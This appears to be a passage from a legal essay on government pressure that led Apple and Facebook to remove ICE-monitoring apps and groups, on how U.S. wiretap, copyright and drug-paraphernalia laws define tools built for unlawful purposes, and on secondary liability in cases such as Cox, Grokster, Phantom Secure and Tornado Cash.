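Kassandra Rosado, who runs a jewelry business, started the Facebook group "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland" in January 2025 after she and other small traders noticed that fear of immigration raids was keeping people away from community events. The group was small until September, when ICE began a publicized surge of arrests in Chicago, and it then grew to nearly 100,000 members. Facebook disabled it in October, after Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist, publicly pointed it out to Bondi and Noem. Bondi then announced that Facebook had removed the group after her department contacted the company.

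Mark Hodges of Indiana made Eyes Up, an app that stores videos of ICE operations and arranges them on a map. He and his moderators review each video before publishing it, and he says the app gives no live information about where agents are. Apple approved Eyes Up in August 2025 and removed it around the time it removed ICEBlock. Apple told Hodges that information from law enforcement showed the app violated its guideline against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content", and it denied his appeal. That guideline has little obvious connection to a video archive, and the argument about live locations does not apply to Eyes Up. An agent might still fear that a video would identify him to someone seeking revenge, but television news carries the same risk.

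Rosado and Hodges's company sued Bondi and Noem, not Apple or Facebook, on February 11, 2026. They first had to show that the officials had caused the removals. The Supreme Court had dismissed a similar challenge in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) because the plaintiffs could not connect the platforms' decisions about their posts to pressure from the Biden administration. Goldman (2026) recounts in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* that Judge Jorge Alonso, in Chicago, found a much clearer connection. Apple and Facebook had previously reviewed and allowed the material, they reversed their decisions immediately after officials contacted them, and the officials publicly took credit.

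The public boasts should be read with some caution. On October 8 Bondi said that "we had Apple and Google take down the ICEBlock apps", but ICEBlock had never been available on Android, though she may have meant similar apps. An official who wants to look effective can also take credit for a decision that a company would have made anyway. The sudden reversals by Apple and Facebook are better evidence, because Apple approved Eyes Up in August and removed it in October, and nothing about the app is known to have changed in between.

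On April 17 Alonso ruled that the plaintiffs were likely to win. He wrote that Bondi and Noem had demanded the removals instead of requesting them, and had hinted at prosecution. When Bondi took credit for the removals on October 8, she added that the government would not stop at arresting violent criminals in the streets. Noem wrote that platforms must be "PROACTIVE" in preventing people from doxxing agents (publishing their personal details) and that the government would prosecute those who did. Alonso conceded that these statements might not be direct threats against the companies, but he considered them "thinly veiled" threats, a phrase from *Bantam Books*.

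The government's best reply is that Bondi made her remark six days after Apple removed the apps, so it can't have caused the removal, and that Noem's threat to prosecute was aimed at people who dox agents. But Noem had already talked in the summer about hunting people down, and a later threat can still discourage a company from restoring what it removed. On balance Alonso's conclusion seems right, especially given how much power an attorney general has over a company. Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, called the case "textbook" censorship and wondered whether it would have come out differently if the two officials had merely posted their thanks to the companies. It might have, since officials who apply the same pressure privately leave a judge much less evidence.

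Calvert (2026) pointed out in *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* that President Trump had condemned this kind of pressure in an executive order on his inauguration day.

The two sides could not agree on the wording of an injunction, so Alonso followed the wording of an earlier order against an Illinois sheriff who had pressed credit-card companies to stop serving the classified-advertising site Backpage. The government asked him to dismiss the case, and he refused on August 4, according to the docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi* page. On November 12 the government agreed to make the injunction permanent. FIRE's *VICTORY*, a statement released the next day, quotes Hodges saying that "it shouldn't take a lawsuit" to get the government to respect people's rights.

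The settlement spared both sides an appeal, which the government might have lost and which might have taken the plaintiffs years. It also meant that no court held a trial on what officials had privately told Apple and Facebook. Other judges may find Alonso's April opinion persuasive, but neither the opinion nor the agreed order binds them, so Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) overstates the settlement's legal effect when it calls it a precedent.

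### What the injunction left to Apple and Facebook

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred the officials and people acting for them from using formal or informal demands or pressure to get Facebook to suppress Rosado's group or Apple to suppress Eyes Up. It also barred them from threatening either company for restoring the group or the app. The government's lawyers had seven days to send the order to both companies, including the people there whom officials had contacted about the removals.

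The order did not require Apple to put Eyes Up back in its store or Facebook to reopen the group. Neither company was a defendant, and each has its own free-speech right to decide what to publish. The order also did not mention ICEBlock or any other tracking app. In mid-November 2026, Focal News reported that Eyes Up was still available from its website and Google's store. Google's decision to keep the app helped Hodges more directly than the injunction did, because Android users could still install it.

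Goldman argued that the government had already won by keeping both services off the platforms for months, and criticized the companies for showing "zero backbone". The criticism is partly fair to Apple, which is one of the world's richest companies and had resisted four senators for more than two months in 2011. But refusing the attorney general would have been riskier, and the benefits would have gone mostly to other people. A company in that position will often give in even when it would probably win in court. That is a good reason for the law to restrain the official who makes the threat rather than rely on the company to resist.

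In a July 2026 letter to Raskin, which CNN reported on September 29, Apple said it had removed ICEBlock and similar apps because of concerns about agents' safety after the Dallas shooting, including concerns the administration had raised. Raskin replied that Apple might be helping the government violate its customers' rights and told it to conduct a new, independent review of whether the apps broke its rules (Sellers, 2026, *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety*).

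Apple's explanation doesn't settle whether it acted freely. The company may have worried about a shooting and also feared the attorney general, and the letter acknowledges that the administration's concerns played a part. The explanation is more convincing for ICEBlock, which reported agents' current locations, than for Eyes Up. If Apple published the information it received from law enforcement, outsiders could better judge whether officials had identified a specific danger or only made a demand.

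Aaron's own lawsuit may bring out more of this. He sued Bondi, Noem and other officials in federal court in Washington, D.C., in December 2025, accusing them of coercing Apple into removing ICEBlock. In mid-November 2026, Focal News described the suit as ongoing. Aaron can rely on the same public boasts as the Chicago plaintiffs, and Bondi named his app when she described her demand. But the government has a stronger safety argument against ICEBlock than against a video archive, and it may argue that live alerts helped people commit crimes and so were not protected speech. If the court agrees, Aaron could lose even after proving that Apple acted under threat.

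## How statutes define a tool built for an unlawful purpose

The officials who wanted the checkpoint apps and ICEBlock removed had no statute that specifically banned them, so they turned to Apple. A legislature that wants to ban evasion software has to define which software it means. This was easy for radar detectors, because a device "designed to detect" police radar is hard to mistake for anything else. It is harder when the banned tool resembles an ordinary microphone, computer program or smoking pipe. American laws on wiretapping, copyright and drug paraphernalia deal with that problem, and some AI statutes now use similar wording.

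### Bugs and ordinary amplifiers

Federal wiretap law bans certain interception devices as well as interception itself. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2512, it is a crime to make, possess, sell or ship a device whose design makes it "primarily useful for the purpose of the surreptitious interception" of conversations or messages. A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant acted intentionally, that the design fits this description, that the defendant knew or had "reason to know" it did, and that there was a link to the mail or to interstate or foreign commerce. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone used the device to intercept anything. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

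A Senate report on the 1968 law listed devices Congress had in mind, including microphones disguised as fountain pens, a transmitter hidden in a martini olive, and the "spike mike", which a spy drives into a wall. The report explained that the ban covers a device only if some feature, such as the spike or the disguise, makes secret listening its main use. Small size alone isn't enough, and a device with innocent uses can still be illegal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* notes that Congress meant to exclude the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events, although they can also pick up distant conversations.

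The Fifth Circuit's *United States of America v. John Francis Schweihs* (1978) shows how narrow this test is. One night in May 1975, the owners of a Fort Lauderdale car repair shop found John Schweihs hiding under a car beside a Wells Fargo office. Police found a homemade amplifier nearby, and someone had attached a voltmeter to the wires in the telephone junction box. Prosecutors argued that burglars were using the equipment to learn whether they had set off the building's silent alarm. A jury convicted Schweihs of possessing an illegal device.

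The appeals court reversed the conviction, even though it accepted that Schweihs may well have built the amplifier for spying and that the burglars were using it that way. Both government experts had agreed that the device was basically an ordinary amplifier that could also boost the sound of a radio or phonograph. Prosecutors pointed to a capacitor that helped the device tap a line undetected, but the judges replied that many ordinary amplifiers contain one.

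Schweihs's amplifier was in practice an anti-enforcement tool, since it would have warned the burglars that the police might be coming. But a ruling that the law banned it would have put many people with homemade audio equipment at risk of prosecution. Prosecutors lose little without such a ban, because they can still charge a burglar with burglary.

### Advertising as evidence of design

Prosecutors rely more on what the seller told customers when the product is software, because it has no spike or disguised casing to show a jury. Bryan Fleming of Michigan sold pcTattletale, an app that recorded what people did on their phones. In a YouTube video, he recommended it to people who suspected a spouse of lying and told them that once it was installed, the spouse "won't be able to see it".

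According to The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution*, a federal agent posing as a marketer approached Fleming in 2021. Fleming sent him banners, one of which called the app the "#1 catch a cheater spy app". The agent then posed as a customer who wanted to put the app on a boyfriend's phone, and Fleming offered to help. Fleming had also told a real customer that the charge could appear on a credit-card bill as a "generic computer scan". He pleaded guilty under section 2512 in January 2026. Smalley reports in *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time* that a judge fined him $5,000 in April and sentenced him to the one day he had already served.

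Fleming's website warned customers not to use the app illegally but also promoted it for spying on partners. His lawyer told the court that Fleming hadn't known such software was illegal until his arrest in December 2022, but he kept the business going until mid-2024, according to heise online's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court*. Ignorance of the law would have been a poor defense, because the law requires a seller to know, or have reason to know, what the product is mainly useful for, but not that Congress has banned it.

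Because Fleming pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether pcTattletale was "primarily useful" for secret interception. The best evidence for this in its design is that the software was hidden from the phone's owner, much as a microphone is disguised as a fountain pen. An employer who monitors staff openly doesn't need to hide the software.

Courts may also treat a seller's advertising as evidence of what a product is designed to do. In the Sixth Circuit's *Luis v. Zang* (2016), Javier Luis sued the maker of WebWatcher, a monitoring program that had allegedly captured his messages to a married woman whose husband had installed it. Luis claimed that the company marketed the program to people who wanted to spy on their spouses. The majority held that this claim, together with his description of how the program worked, supported an inference that it was primarily useful for secret interception.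 The dissenting judge was uncertain that the marketing materials showed this. The ruling let the lawsuit continue but did not decide whether Luis's claims were true.

Section 2512 also makes some advertising a crime. It bans advertising "any other" device in a way that promotes its use for secret interception, so a shop can legally sell an ordinary recorder but break the law by advertising it for bugging a neighbor's office. According to the Justice Department's manual, which cites a 1974 appeals court decision, the ban applies even if the secret recording would be legal, as it is under federal law when one person on a call records it. Applying the ban to legal recordings goes too far, because it punishes sellers for suggesting something their customers may lawfully do. That application might not survive a challenge today, since the Supreme Court extended First Amendment protection to ordinary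 advertising only after 1974.

### Copyright law's three alternatives

Publishers use digital locks to control who can open or copy films, games and e-books. Congress banned the sale of tools for breaking these locks in 1998. Section 1201 of the *Copyright Law of the United States* covers a product that meets any one of three tests:

- **Design:** it is "primarily designed or produced for the purpose of circumventing" a lock.
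- **Other uses:** it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use other than to circumvent".
- **Marketing:** the seller, or someone working with the seller, markets it for use in circumventing.

These alternatives make the law hard to avoid. If the seller's advertisements are harmless, a publisher can point to internal messages about why the company built the product. If there are no such messages, the publisher can show that customers have little reason to buy it other than circumvention. The marketing test in the *Copyright Law of the United States* also covers advertising by anyone "acting in concert" with the seller, if the seller knows about it, so a company can't avoid the test by having a partner make the incriminating claims.

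The law also covers any "component, or part" of a product. A developer who hides a lock-breaking feature inside a legitimate video editor may therefore be liable for that feature, even if most customers only edit video. Section 2512 applies to a "device" and does not mention parts of a larger product in the same way.

Section 1201 has exemptions for police and intelligence work, for making programs compatible with each other, for encryption research and for security testing. In reviews every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also allow groups of users to break certain locks, but those temporary exemptions don't protect someone who sells the tools. For example, a blind reader may be allowed to unlock an e-book so that a computer can read it aloud, even though it is illegal to sell her a program that unlocks it.

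The Russian company Elcomsoft challenged this breadth after prosecutors charged it over a program that removed restrictions from Adobe e-books. In 2002, a federal court in California ruled that the ban violated neither due process nor free speech, according to LexPlug's *United States v. Elcom Ltd*. The vagueness argument was weak because selling the tool is illegal whether customers make lawful copies or pirate ones, so a seller doesn't have to guess which they will make.

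A jury nevertheless acquitted Elcomsoft that December. A publisher can win a civil case without showing that the seller meant to break the law, but criminal penalties require a willful violation for commercial advantage or private gain. The judge had told the jurors that they could convict only if Elcomsoft knew its conduct was illegal. Fleming's plea of ignorance helped him little under the wiretap law but might have been a good defense here.

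### The Flipside's roach clips

In 1978 the Illinois village of Hoffman Estates began requiring a license to sell any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The license cost $150, and the shop had to record each buyer's name and address for the police to inspect. Selling without a license carried a fine of $10 to $500 a day. The rule was nominally milder than a ban, but few shops would want to register as sellers of drug equipment, and few customers would give their names and addresses.

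The Flipside, a local shop that sold records and smoking accessories, sued before the village enforced the rule. A federal appeals court found the wording too vague and worried that police might apply it to a paper clip displayed next to *Rolling Stone* magazine. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed without dissent in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982).

Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion interpreted the two halves of the definition differently. "Designed" refers to the features the manufacturer gave an item, regardless of what the shopkeeper or customer intends. It covers items that people mainly use with illegal drugs because of those features. The Flipside sold roach clips, which hold the end of a marijuana cigarette, and the police chief testified that he had never seen one used for anything else. "Marketed" refers to the shop's deliberate choices about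 display. This half requires proof of intent, because a shop can hardly market something for a purpose without intending that purpose. The Flipside had put *High Times* and a marijuana grower's guide near its pipes and rolling papers, beside a sign saying that customers must be 18 to buy "head supplies".

That evidence also defeated the vagueness claim. A business that challenges a law before anyone enforces it normally has to show that the law is vague in all its applications, and the village's ordinance clearly applied to some of the Flipside's goods. Marshall added that courts tolerate more uncertainty in business regulation, because a company can study the rules or ask officials what they mean. He also rejected the shop's free-speech claim, because the village did not restrict the sale of the magazines and a government may ban advertising that proposes an illegal transaction.

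Marshall acknowledged the risk of unfair enforcement. The village's president, attorney and police chief had given confused testimony about which items the rule covered, and they expected officers to use their judgment. He left that problem for a later case with evidence of what the police had actually done. He also said a stricter vagueness test should apply to laws that interfere with free speech. A ban on apps that report police locations would probably face that test, but a ban on software that falsifies a company's records probably would not.

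### What a seller must know about the customers

Congress passed a criminal law on drug paraphernalia in 1986. It covered equipment "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs, and the current law keeps that definition. The Supreme Court considered whose intention counts in the case of Lana Acty, who ran an Iowa shop that sold bongs and advertised "Coke Kits". A jury convicted her of paraphernalia, cocaine and money-laundering offenses, and she received nine years in prison and a $150,000 fine.

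In *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994), Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that "primarily intended" describes how customers generally are likely to use an item, not what the seller hopes they will do. If prosecutors had to prove that a seller wanted people to take drugs, a seller who cared only about the money would go free. But prosecutors must still prove that the seller knew customers were likely to use the goods with drugs, which is a stricter standard than the wiretap law's "reason to know." They don't have to prove that the seller knew about any particular customer or knew that the goods met the legal definition of paraphernalia.

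Acty's vagueness challenge failed for three reasons. The statute listed 15 kinds of item that always count as drug paraphernalia, including bongs and roach clips. It gave eight factors for judging other items, such as their instructions and how a shop displays them, and it exempted goods traditionally used with tobacco. It also required knowledge, which protected sellers who did not know what their customers were doing. Blackmun admitted that scales, razor blades and mirrors might be harder cases, but Acty's shop was too devoted to drug equipment to be a good test of them.

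Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but thought a seller's intention should also be enough. In his example, a druggist who explains how to take cocaine through a drinking straw has turned the straw into paraphernalia. The majority replied that one customer's remark about using paper clips as roach clips doesn't make a box of paper clips paraphernalia. The majority's rule is safer for ordinary shops, but it can miss a seller who clearly wants to help a few criminals if most of the seller's customers are honest.

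The federal wiretap law has also survived a vagueness challenge. In *United States v. Spy Factory, Inc.* (Southern District of New York, 1997), a chain with shops in at least 15 cities faced a 70-count indictment over spying equipment. Judge Sonia Sotomayor, who later joined the Supreme Court, refused to dismiss the charges for vagueness.

### The four definitions compared

| Law | Evidence that counts | State of mind | Exemptions | Typical error |
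|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap law | Mainly design; marketing may support it; a single buyer's use does not count | Knew or had reason to know what the design is mainly useful for | Communications providers, governments and their contractors | Misses ordinary equipment that someone acquires for spying |
| Copyright law | Design, lack of other commercial use, or marketing | Willfulness for a crime; a civil case needs no intent to break the law | Police, compatibility work, encryption research, security testing | Catches tools that some buyers need for lawful purposes |
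| Hoffman Estates ordinance | Manufacturer's features, or the shop's display | Intent for "marketed"; none stated for "designed" | None, but a licensed shop may sell | Leaves unclear cases to police judgment |
| Federal paraphernalia law | Design, instructions, display and likely use by customers generally | Knew that customers were likely to use the item with drugs | Traditional tobacco goods; people authorized by law | Gives uncertain results for everyday items |

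Unlike the Clean Air Act's "principal effect" rule, none of these laws makes a product's effect decisive. Copyright law's test of other commercial uses comes closest, because it depends on what customers actually get from a product.

### A delivery app that hides trips

A hypothetical app plans routes for delivery companies and logs every trip. Labor inspectors use the log to check drivers' hours. The developer adds a mode that leaves chosen trips out of the inspectors' copy. A company can use the mode to hide unpaid overtime, and a driver who takes the van home can use it to keep a weekend doctor's visit private. None of the four laws covers this app, but a legislature could apply their wording to tools for hiding work from inspectors.

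Suppose the app has 1,000 customers. In the first case, the developer advertises only faster routes, and 100 customers turn on the mode, 50 to hide work and 50 to hide private trips. In the second, the software and its use are the same, but some advertisements promise to keep overtime "off the inspector's screen". In the third, the developer again advertises only faster routes, but 900 customers use the mode to hide work and 20 use it to hide private trips.

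| Borrowed wording | Neutral ads, 50 hide work | Evasion ads, 50 hide work | Neutral ads, 900 hide work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap law | Legal | App probably legal, ads illegal | Probably legal |
| Copyright law | Depends on why the developer built the mode | Illegal | Illegal |
| Hoffman Estates ordinance | No license needed | License needed | License probably needed |
| Federal paraphernalia law | Legal | Probably legal for most sales | Illegal if the developer knows |

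If the advertising is neutral and few customers evade the law, the result depends on whether a court looks at the whole app or only the added mode. Only 5% of the app's customers hide work, but 50% of the mode's users do. Copyright law's reference to a "component, or part" would let a court judge the mode separately. The other half of the mode's users have a lawful reason to use it, which is too many to call its lawful use "limited", so a prosecutor would have to prove that the mode was primarily designed to hide work. A message from the developer proposing the mode as a way to avoid overtime fines would be strong evidence.

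The evasion advertisements would satisfy the marketing tests in the copyright law and the ordinance. Under the wiretap wording, the advertisements would be illegal, but the app would probably remain legal because its design is still mainly useful for planning routes. The result under the paraphernalia wording is the least certain. Customers in general don't hide work, so the majority's approach in *Posters 'N' Things* would protect most sales. But Blackmun accepted that the way a particular shop displays and sells an ordinary item can make it paraphernalia, and a prosecutor could use that against copies sold through the evasion advertisements. Scalia's approach would make it easier to convict the developer, who plainly intended to help those buyers.

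When 900 customers use the app to hide work, the paraphernalia wording covers it as soon as the developer knows this. Copyright law's test of other uses also covers the mode, because only 20 of its 920 users have another reason to use it. The ordinance probably applies too, since people now use the app principally to hide work and can do so because of a feature the developer built. The wiretap wording probably still doesn't apply, because the code is the same as when only 50 customers misused it, and the *Schweihs* court refused to let a bad use change the classification of an ordinary design. A prosecutor could answer that 900 customers are better evidence of what a design is useful for than one burglar is.

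Copyright law's wording works best for the second and third versions. It lets a court order the hidden mode removed and leave the route planner on sale, so honest customers lose very little. It works less well for the first version, because two identical apps could be treated differently if only one developer kept an incriminating message.

### Relabeling

A developer who learns of the ban might rename the feature "privacy mode" and delete every mention of inspectors. This would defeat a test based only on marketing, as long as the old advertisements were gone. The other tests would produce the same results, because the app's design and customers would not have changed. Acty's shop changed its name from Forbidden Fruit to World Wide Imports, but this did not help her because the shop still sold bongs.

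Relabeling still makes the product harder to sell, because people who want to dodge inspectors have to find it, and "privacy mode" is a much weaker pitch to them than a promise to hide overtime. Some sellers will hint at the purpose, and others will state it frankly when a customer asks, which is why Fleming's emails were useful to investigators. But his case shows how much a prosecution can depend on a careless defendant. Federal agents had begun looking at more than 100 websites selling such software, and few sellers were as open about its purpose as he was. A marketing test therefore works best alongside a design test, as in the copyright law.

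### Use that changes after the sale

A bong's features don't change after it is sold, but an app can gain a feature overnight, and customers can discover a use that its developer never considered. A definition based only on the original design handles such new uses badly. If the developer honestly built the mode for private trips and 900 companies began using it to hide overtime, the app would still fall outside the definition.

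The copyright and paraphernalia wordings can cover the change because they apply to each new sale under the conditions at the time. The developer who sold the app innocently in March could break the law by selling it in September, after learning how customers use it. That is fair to the developer, but the copies already sold would keep working. An update that adds the mode to old copies is an easier case, since the copyright wording covers anyone who provides a component.

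When a product depends on the seller's servers, the seller may also be responsible for what it does after the sale. In *Luis*, the Sixth Circuit stressed that WebWatcher allegedly kept sending captured messages to the company's computers after the sale. The majority thought this could make the company responsible for the interception itself, separately from the claim that it had made an illegal device. A route app that stores its logs online would be in a similar position, because the developer would help to hide every trip.

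### Security researchers

Researchers have to study evasion tools so that inspectors can recognize them, and they may need to buy one, take it apart or build a copy. The wiretap law is the worst model for this work because it punishes possession and exempts only communications providers, governments and their contractors. A university researcher who buys spyware to learn how to detect it has no express protection, even if the spyware stays on a test phone. Prosecutors would have little reason to charge that researcher, but they do charge people with possession. In 2014 the U.S. Department of Justice announced that a California resident had pleaded guilty to possessing an interception device as well as to intercepting communications.

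Copyright law treats researchers better, though its exemptions have conditions. Security testers need permission from the computer's owner, so they can test their own phones but can't probe a company's servers uninvited. Encryption researchers may build tools and share them with collaborators. Researchers who publish a working tool for everyone have a weaker claim to the exemption, because strangers can use it to break digital locks.

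The federal paraphernalia law protects many researchers without mentioning them, because it does not criminalize simple possession and it defines paraphernalia by how customers are likely to use it. If a researcher copied the trip-hiding mode and supplied it only to labor inspectors, those customers would almost certainly use it lawfully. The same copy might need a license under the Hoffman Estates wording, because "designed for use" depends on the product's features, regardless of who buys it. The village could exempt people who supply inspectors and check their claims against the sales register it already required.

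## When makers and sellers answer for what users do

Even when no statute bans a product, its maker or seller may face secondary liability for what customers do with it. A prosecutor or plaintiff has to connect the seller to the customer's offense, usually by showing that the seller meant to help. The sale alone is not enough, so a hardware shop isn't liable for every burglary committed with a crowbar it sold. A British court held that by advertising radar detectors, Invicta Plastics had incited drivers to use them without a license. American courts have developed much of the law in copyright cases, because film and music companies prefer to sue one business rather than thousands of people copying at home.

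### From video recorders to internet access

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios tried to hold Sony liable for its Betamax video recorder, which customers could use to copy television programs illegally. A lower court ruled for the studios, describing infringement as the recorder's most conspicuous or major use. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 5–4 because the Betamax was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a program at home to watch later.

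The word "capable" makes the *Sony* test more favorable to sellers than most statutory purpose tests. Under it, the developer of the hypothetical delivery app would probably not be liable even if most customers used the app to hide work from inspectors, because it can also plan routes.

The Court limited that protection in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Two companies distributed software that let people copy files directly from each other's computers. They had promoted it as a way to infringe copyrights and had courted users of an earlier infringing service. The justices held that even though the software had lawful uses, a jury could find the companies liable for inducement, which means actively encouraging others to break the law.

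*Sony* and *Grokster* left open what happens when a seller doesn't encourage lawbreaking but knows which customers are breaking the law. Sony Music and other copyright owners raised that question when they sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Their contractor, MarkMonitor, had sent Cox 163,148 notices in roughly two years, each identifying a connection used to share music illegally. A jury found Cox liable for infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or almost $100,000 per work.

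In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower court's judgment. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement through specific acts or that the service is "tailored to that infringement", meaning that it is not capable of substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Knowing that some customers will infringe and failing to stop them is not enough. Cox had not promoted piracy, and internet access has many lawful uses.

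All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, objected to limiting the proof to these two kinds. In her hypothetical, a man tells Cox that he needs a new connection because another provider cut him off after years of piracy, and the majority's rule lets Cox sell him one without risk of liability. Sotomayor would also have let copyright owners rely on the general law of aiding and abetting, under which a person who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone, can be liable even without wanting anyone shot. Cox would still have won, because a notice identified a connection but not the person using it, who could be anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password.

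Sotomayor's example shows a weakness in the majority's rule. A seller who avoids incriminating advertisements can keep serving a customer who has announced an unlawful plan, as long as the product has other uses. The rule gives companies more certainty, and they don't have to cut off a whole family because one member is accused. But the rule is an interpretation of the Copyright Act, and Congress could write a stricter one for copyright or any other field.

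### Why knowing about some offenders is not enough

Sotomayor wanted to use the broader doctrine of aiding and abetting, which makes a helper liable for someone else's wrong. The Supreme Court has recently applied it to two industries whose products sometimes reach very dangerous people.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State (ISIS) attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit members and raise money, and had not done enough to remove its accounts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. According to Courthouse News, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the allegations did not suggest that the companies had culpably joined in the attack or tried to make it succeed. ISIS had used services open to almost everyone, and the plaintiffs did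 not allege that its accounts got special treatment. The connection between those services and the attack was also remote.

Two years later, Mexico tried a similar argument against seven American gun manufacturers. A federal law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, but it has an exception for companies that knowingly violate laws on the sale of guns. Mexico argued that the exception applied because the manufacturers had aided dealers who illegally sold guns to buyers for the drug cartels. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, accepted that some of these sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it, but ruled against Mexico. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped with.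 It also had not plausibly alleged that they treated rogue dealers differently from honest ones.

Justice Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that breaks the law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025). Mexico had also complained about pistols with Spanish names and pictures from Mexican history, which it said the cartels coveted. Kagan replied that such guns might appeal just as much to law-abiding Hispanic Americans. A design's appeal to criminals is therefore weak evidence against its maker when many honest buyers may like it for the same reason. Howe's *Justices reject Mexico's suit* reports that Justice Jackson, in a separate opinion, said Mexico was faulting the industry for practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit".

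A seller's knowledge still matters under these decisions. Mexico could not point to specific transactions, so it had to allege "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance", a phrase from *Taamneh*. A plaintiff who can show that a company knowingly helped a particular offender may need to prove much less. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. The company's knowledge counted because the company also kept trying to sell him more, using discounts to encourage his large orders.

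A maker of plate frames who hears that some customers use them to skip tolls is in roughly the same position as the gun manufacturers. The maker's position is much worse if a customer writes that he wants to avoid tolls and the maker sends him a better model.

### Phantom Secure's phones

Vincent Ramos, the head of the Canadian company Phantom Secure, went much further than the gun manufacturers. His company bought ordinary BlackBerry phones, removed features such as the camera and microphone, and installed encrypted messaging. Customers paid thousands of dollars for a subscription, and new ones generally needed an existing customer to vouch for them. Undercover officers posing as drug traffickers recorded Ramos telling them that the company had made the phones for drug trafficking too.

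American agents arrested him in March 2018. He pleaded guilty that October to a racketeering conspiracy and admitted that Phantom Secure had helped its customers distribute drugs. In 2019 a federal judge in San Diego sentenced him to nine years in prison, and he agreed to forfeit $80 million.

The recorded conversations tied Ramos's choices to a criminal purpose. Encryption alone would have been weak evidence, since millions of people use encrypted apps such as WhatsApp, and a journalist or a company negotiating a merger has good reasons to keep messages secret. A nervous business might also require an introduction to keep out fraudsters. The conversations also distinguish Ramos from the maker of a popular messaging app, who may know that traffickers use it but doesn't seek them out or tailor the service to them. Because Ramos pleaded guilty, however, his case produced no ruling on how much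 of this evidence a prosecutor needs.

### Tornado Cash and Roman Storm

Transfers of the cryptocurrency Ether appear on a public ledger, so anyone who learns which address belongs to a person can see that person's payments. A mixer pools many users' money, which makes it hard to match deposits with withdrawals. This helps people hide their savings from employers and thieves, but it also helps thieves hide stolen money. Roman Storm was one of three founders of a mixer called Tornado Cash.

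In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. It deadlocked on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade sanctions, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

Prosecutors relied on both how Tornado Cash was promoted and what Storm knew. *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, says that more than $1 billion in criminal money passed through the mixer and that its founders made over $12 million in profit. It emphasizes that Tornado Cash advertised untraceable, anonymous transactions. Storm also kept the service running after the FBI publicly blamed the Lazarus Group, North Korean hackers under American sanctions, for a huge theft whose proceeds were moving through the mixer.

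Storm's lawyers responded with a 103-page motion for acquittal. According to DL News' *Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm asks judge to toss conviction*, they argued that he had updated the software to make it easier for everyone to use, and that prosecutors had no evidence he did so to help criminals. They wrote that this left only a "negligence theory" that he knew about the criminals and did too little to stop them. They also argued that Tornado Cash could not be a money transmitter because it never took control of users' funds, and that the First Amendment protects publishing software. They objected to a trial in New York because Storm lives in Washington State.

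The charge makes the verdict less surprising. In May 2025 prosecutors had dropped the part based on federal registration rules, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case* (2025). They kept the part that covers transmitting money the defendant knows is criminal proceeds or is intended to promote crime. Under that part, prosecutors have to prove that the transmitter knew this, but not that the transmitter wanted the theft to succeed. Storm's best argument against the conviction is that software can't "transmit" money it never holds, and that question is harder to settle.

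After the Supreme Court decided *Cox*, Storm's lawyers sent the ruling to the trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla. Prosecutors called it irrelevant. They said Cox had a system for dealing with infringement that was 98% effective, while Storm told theft victims he had little control over Tornado Cash even though he and his partners made more than 250 changes to its infrastructure. The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026) also reports the prosecutors' claim that the founders had discussed "feasible measures" against crime and decided not to adopt them.

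Both sides have a point about *Cox*. It is a civil copyright case and can't remove the word "knowing" from a criminal statute. But prosecutors still have to show that Storm joined a criminal agreement, and his failure to block thieves doesn't prove that he agreed to help them. His alleged lies are better evidence, because someone who had only built a neutral tool would have less reason to mislead the victims.

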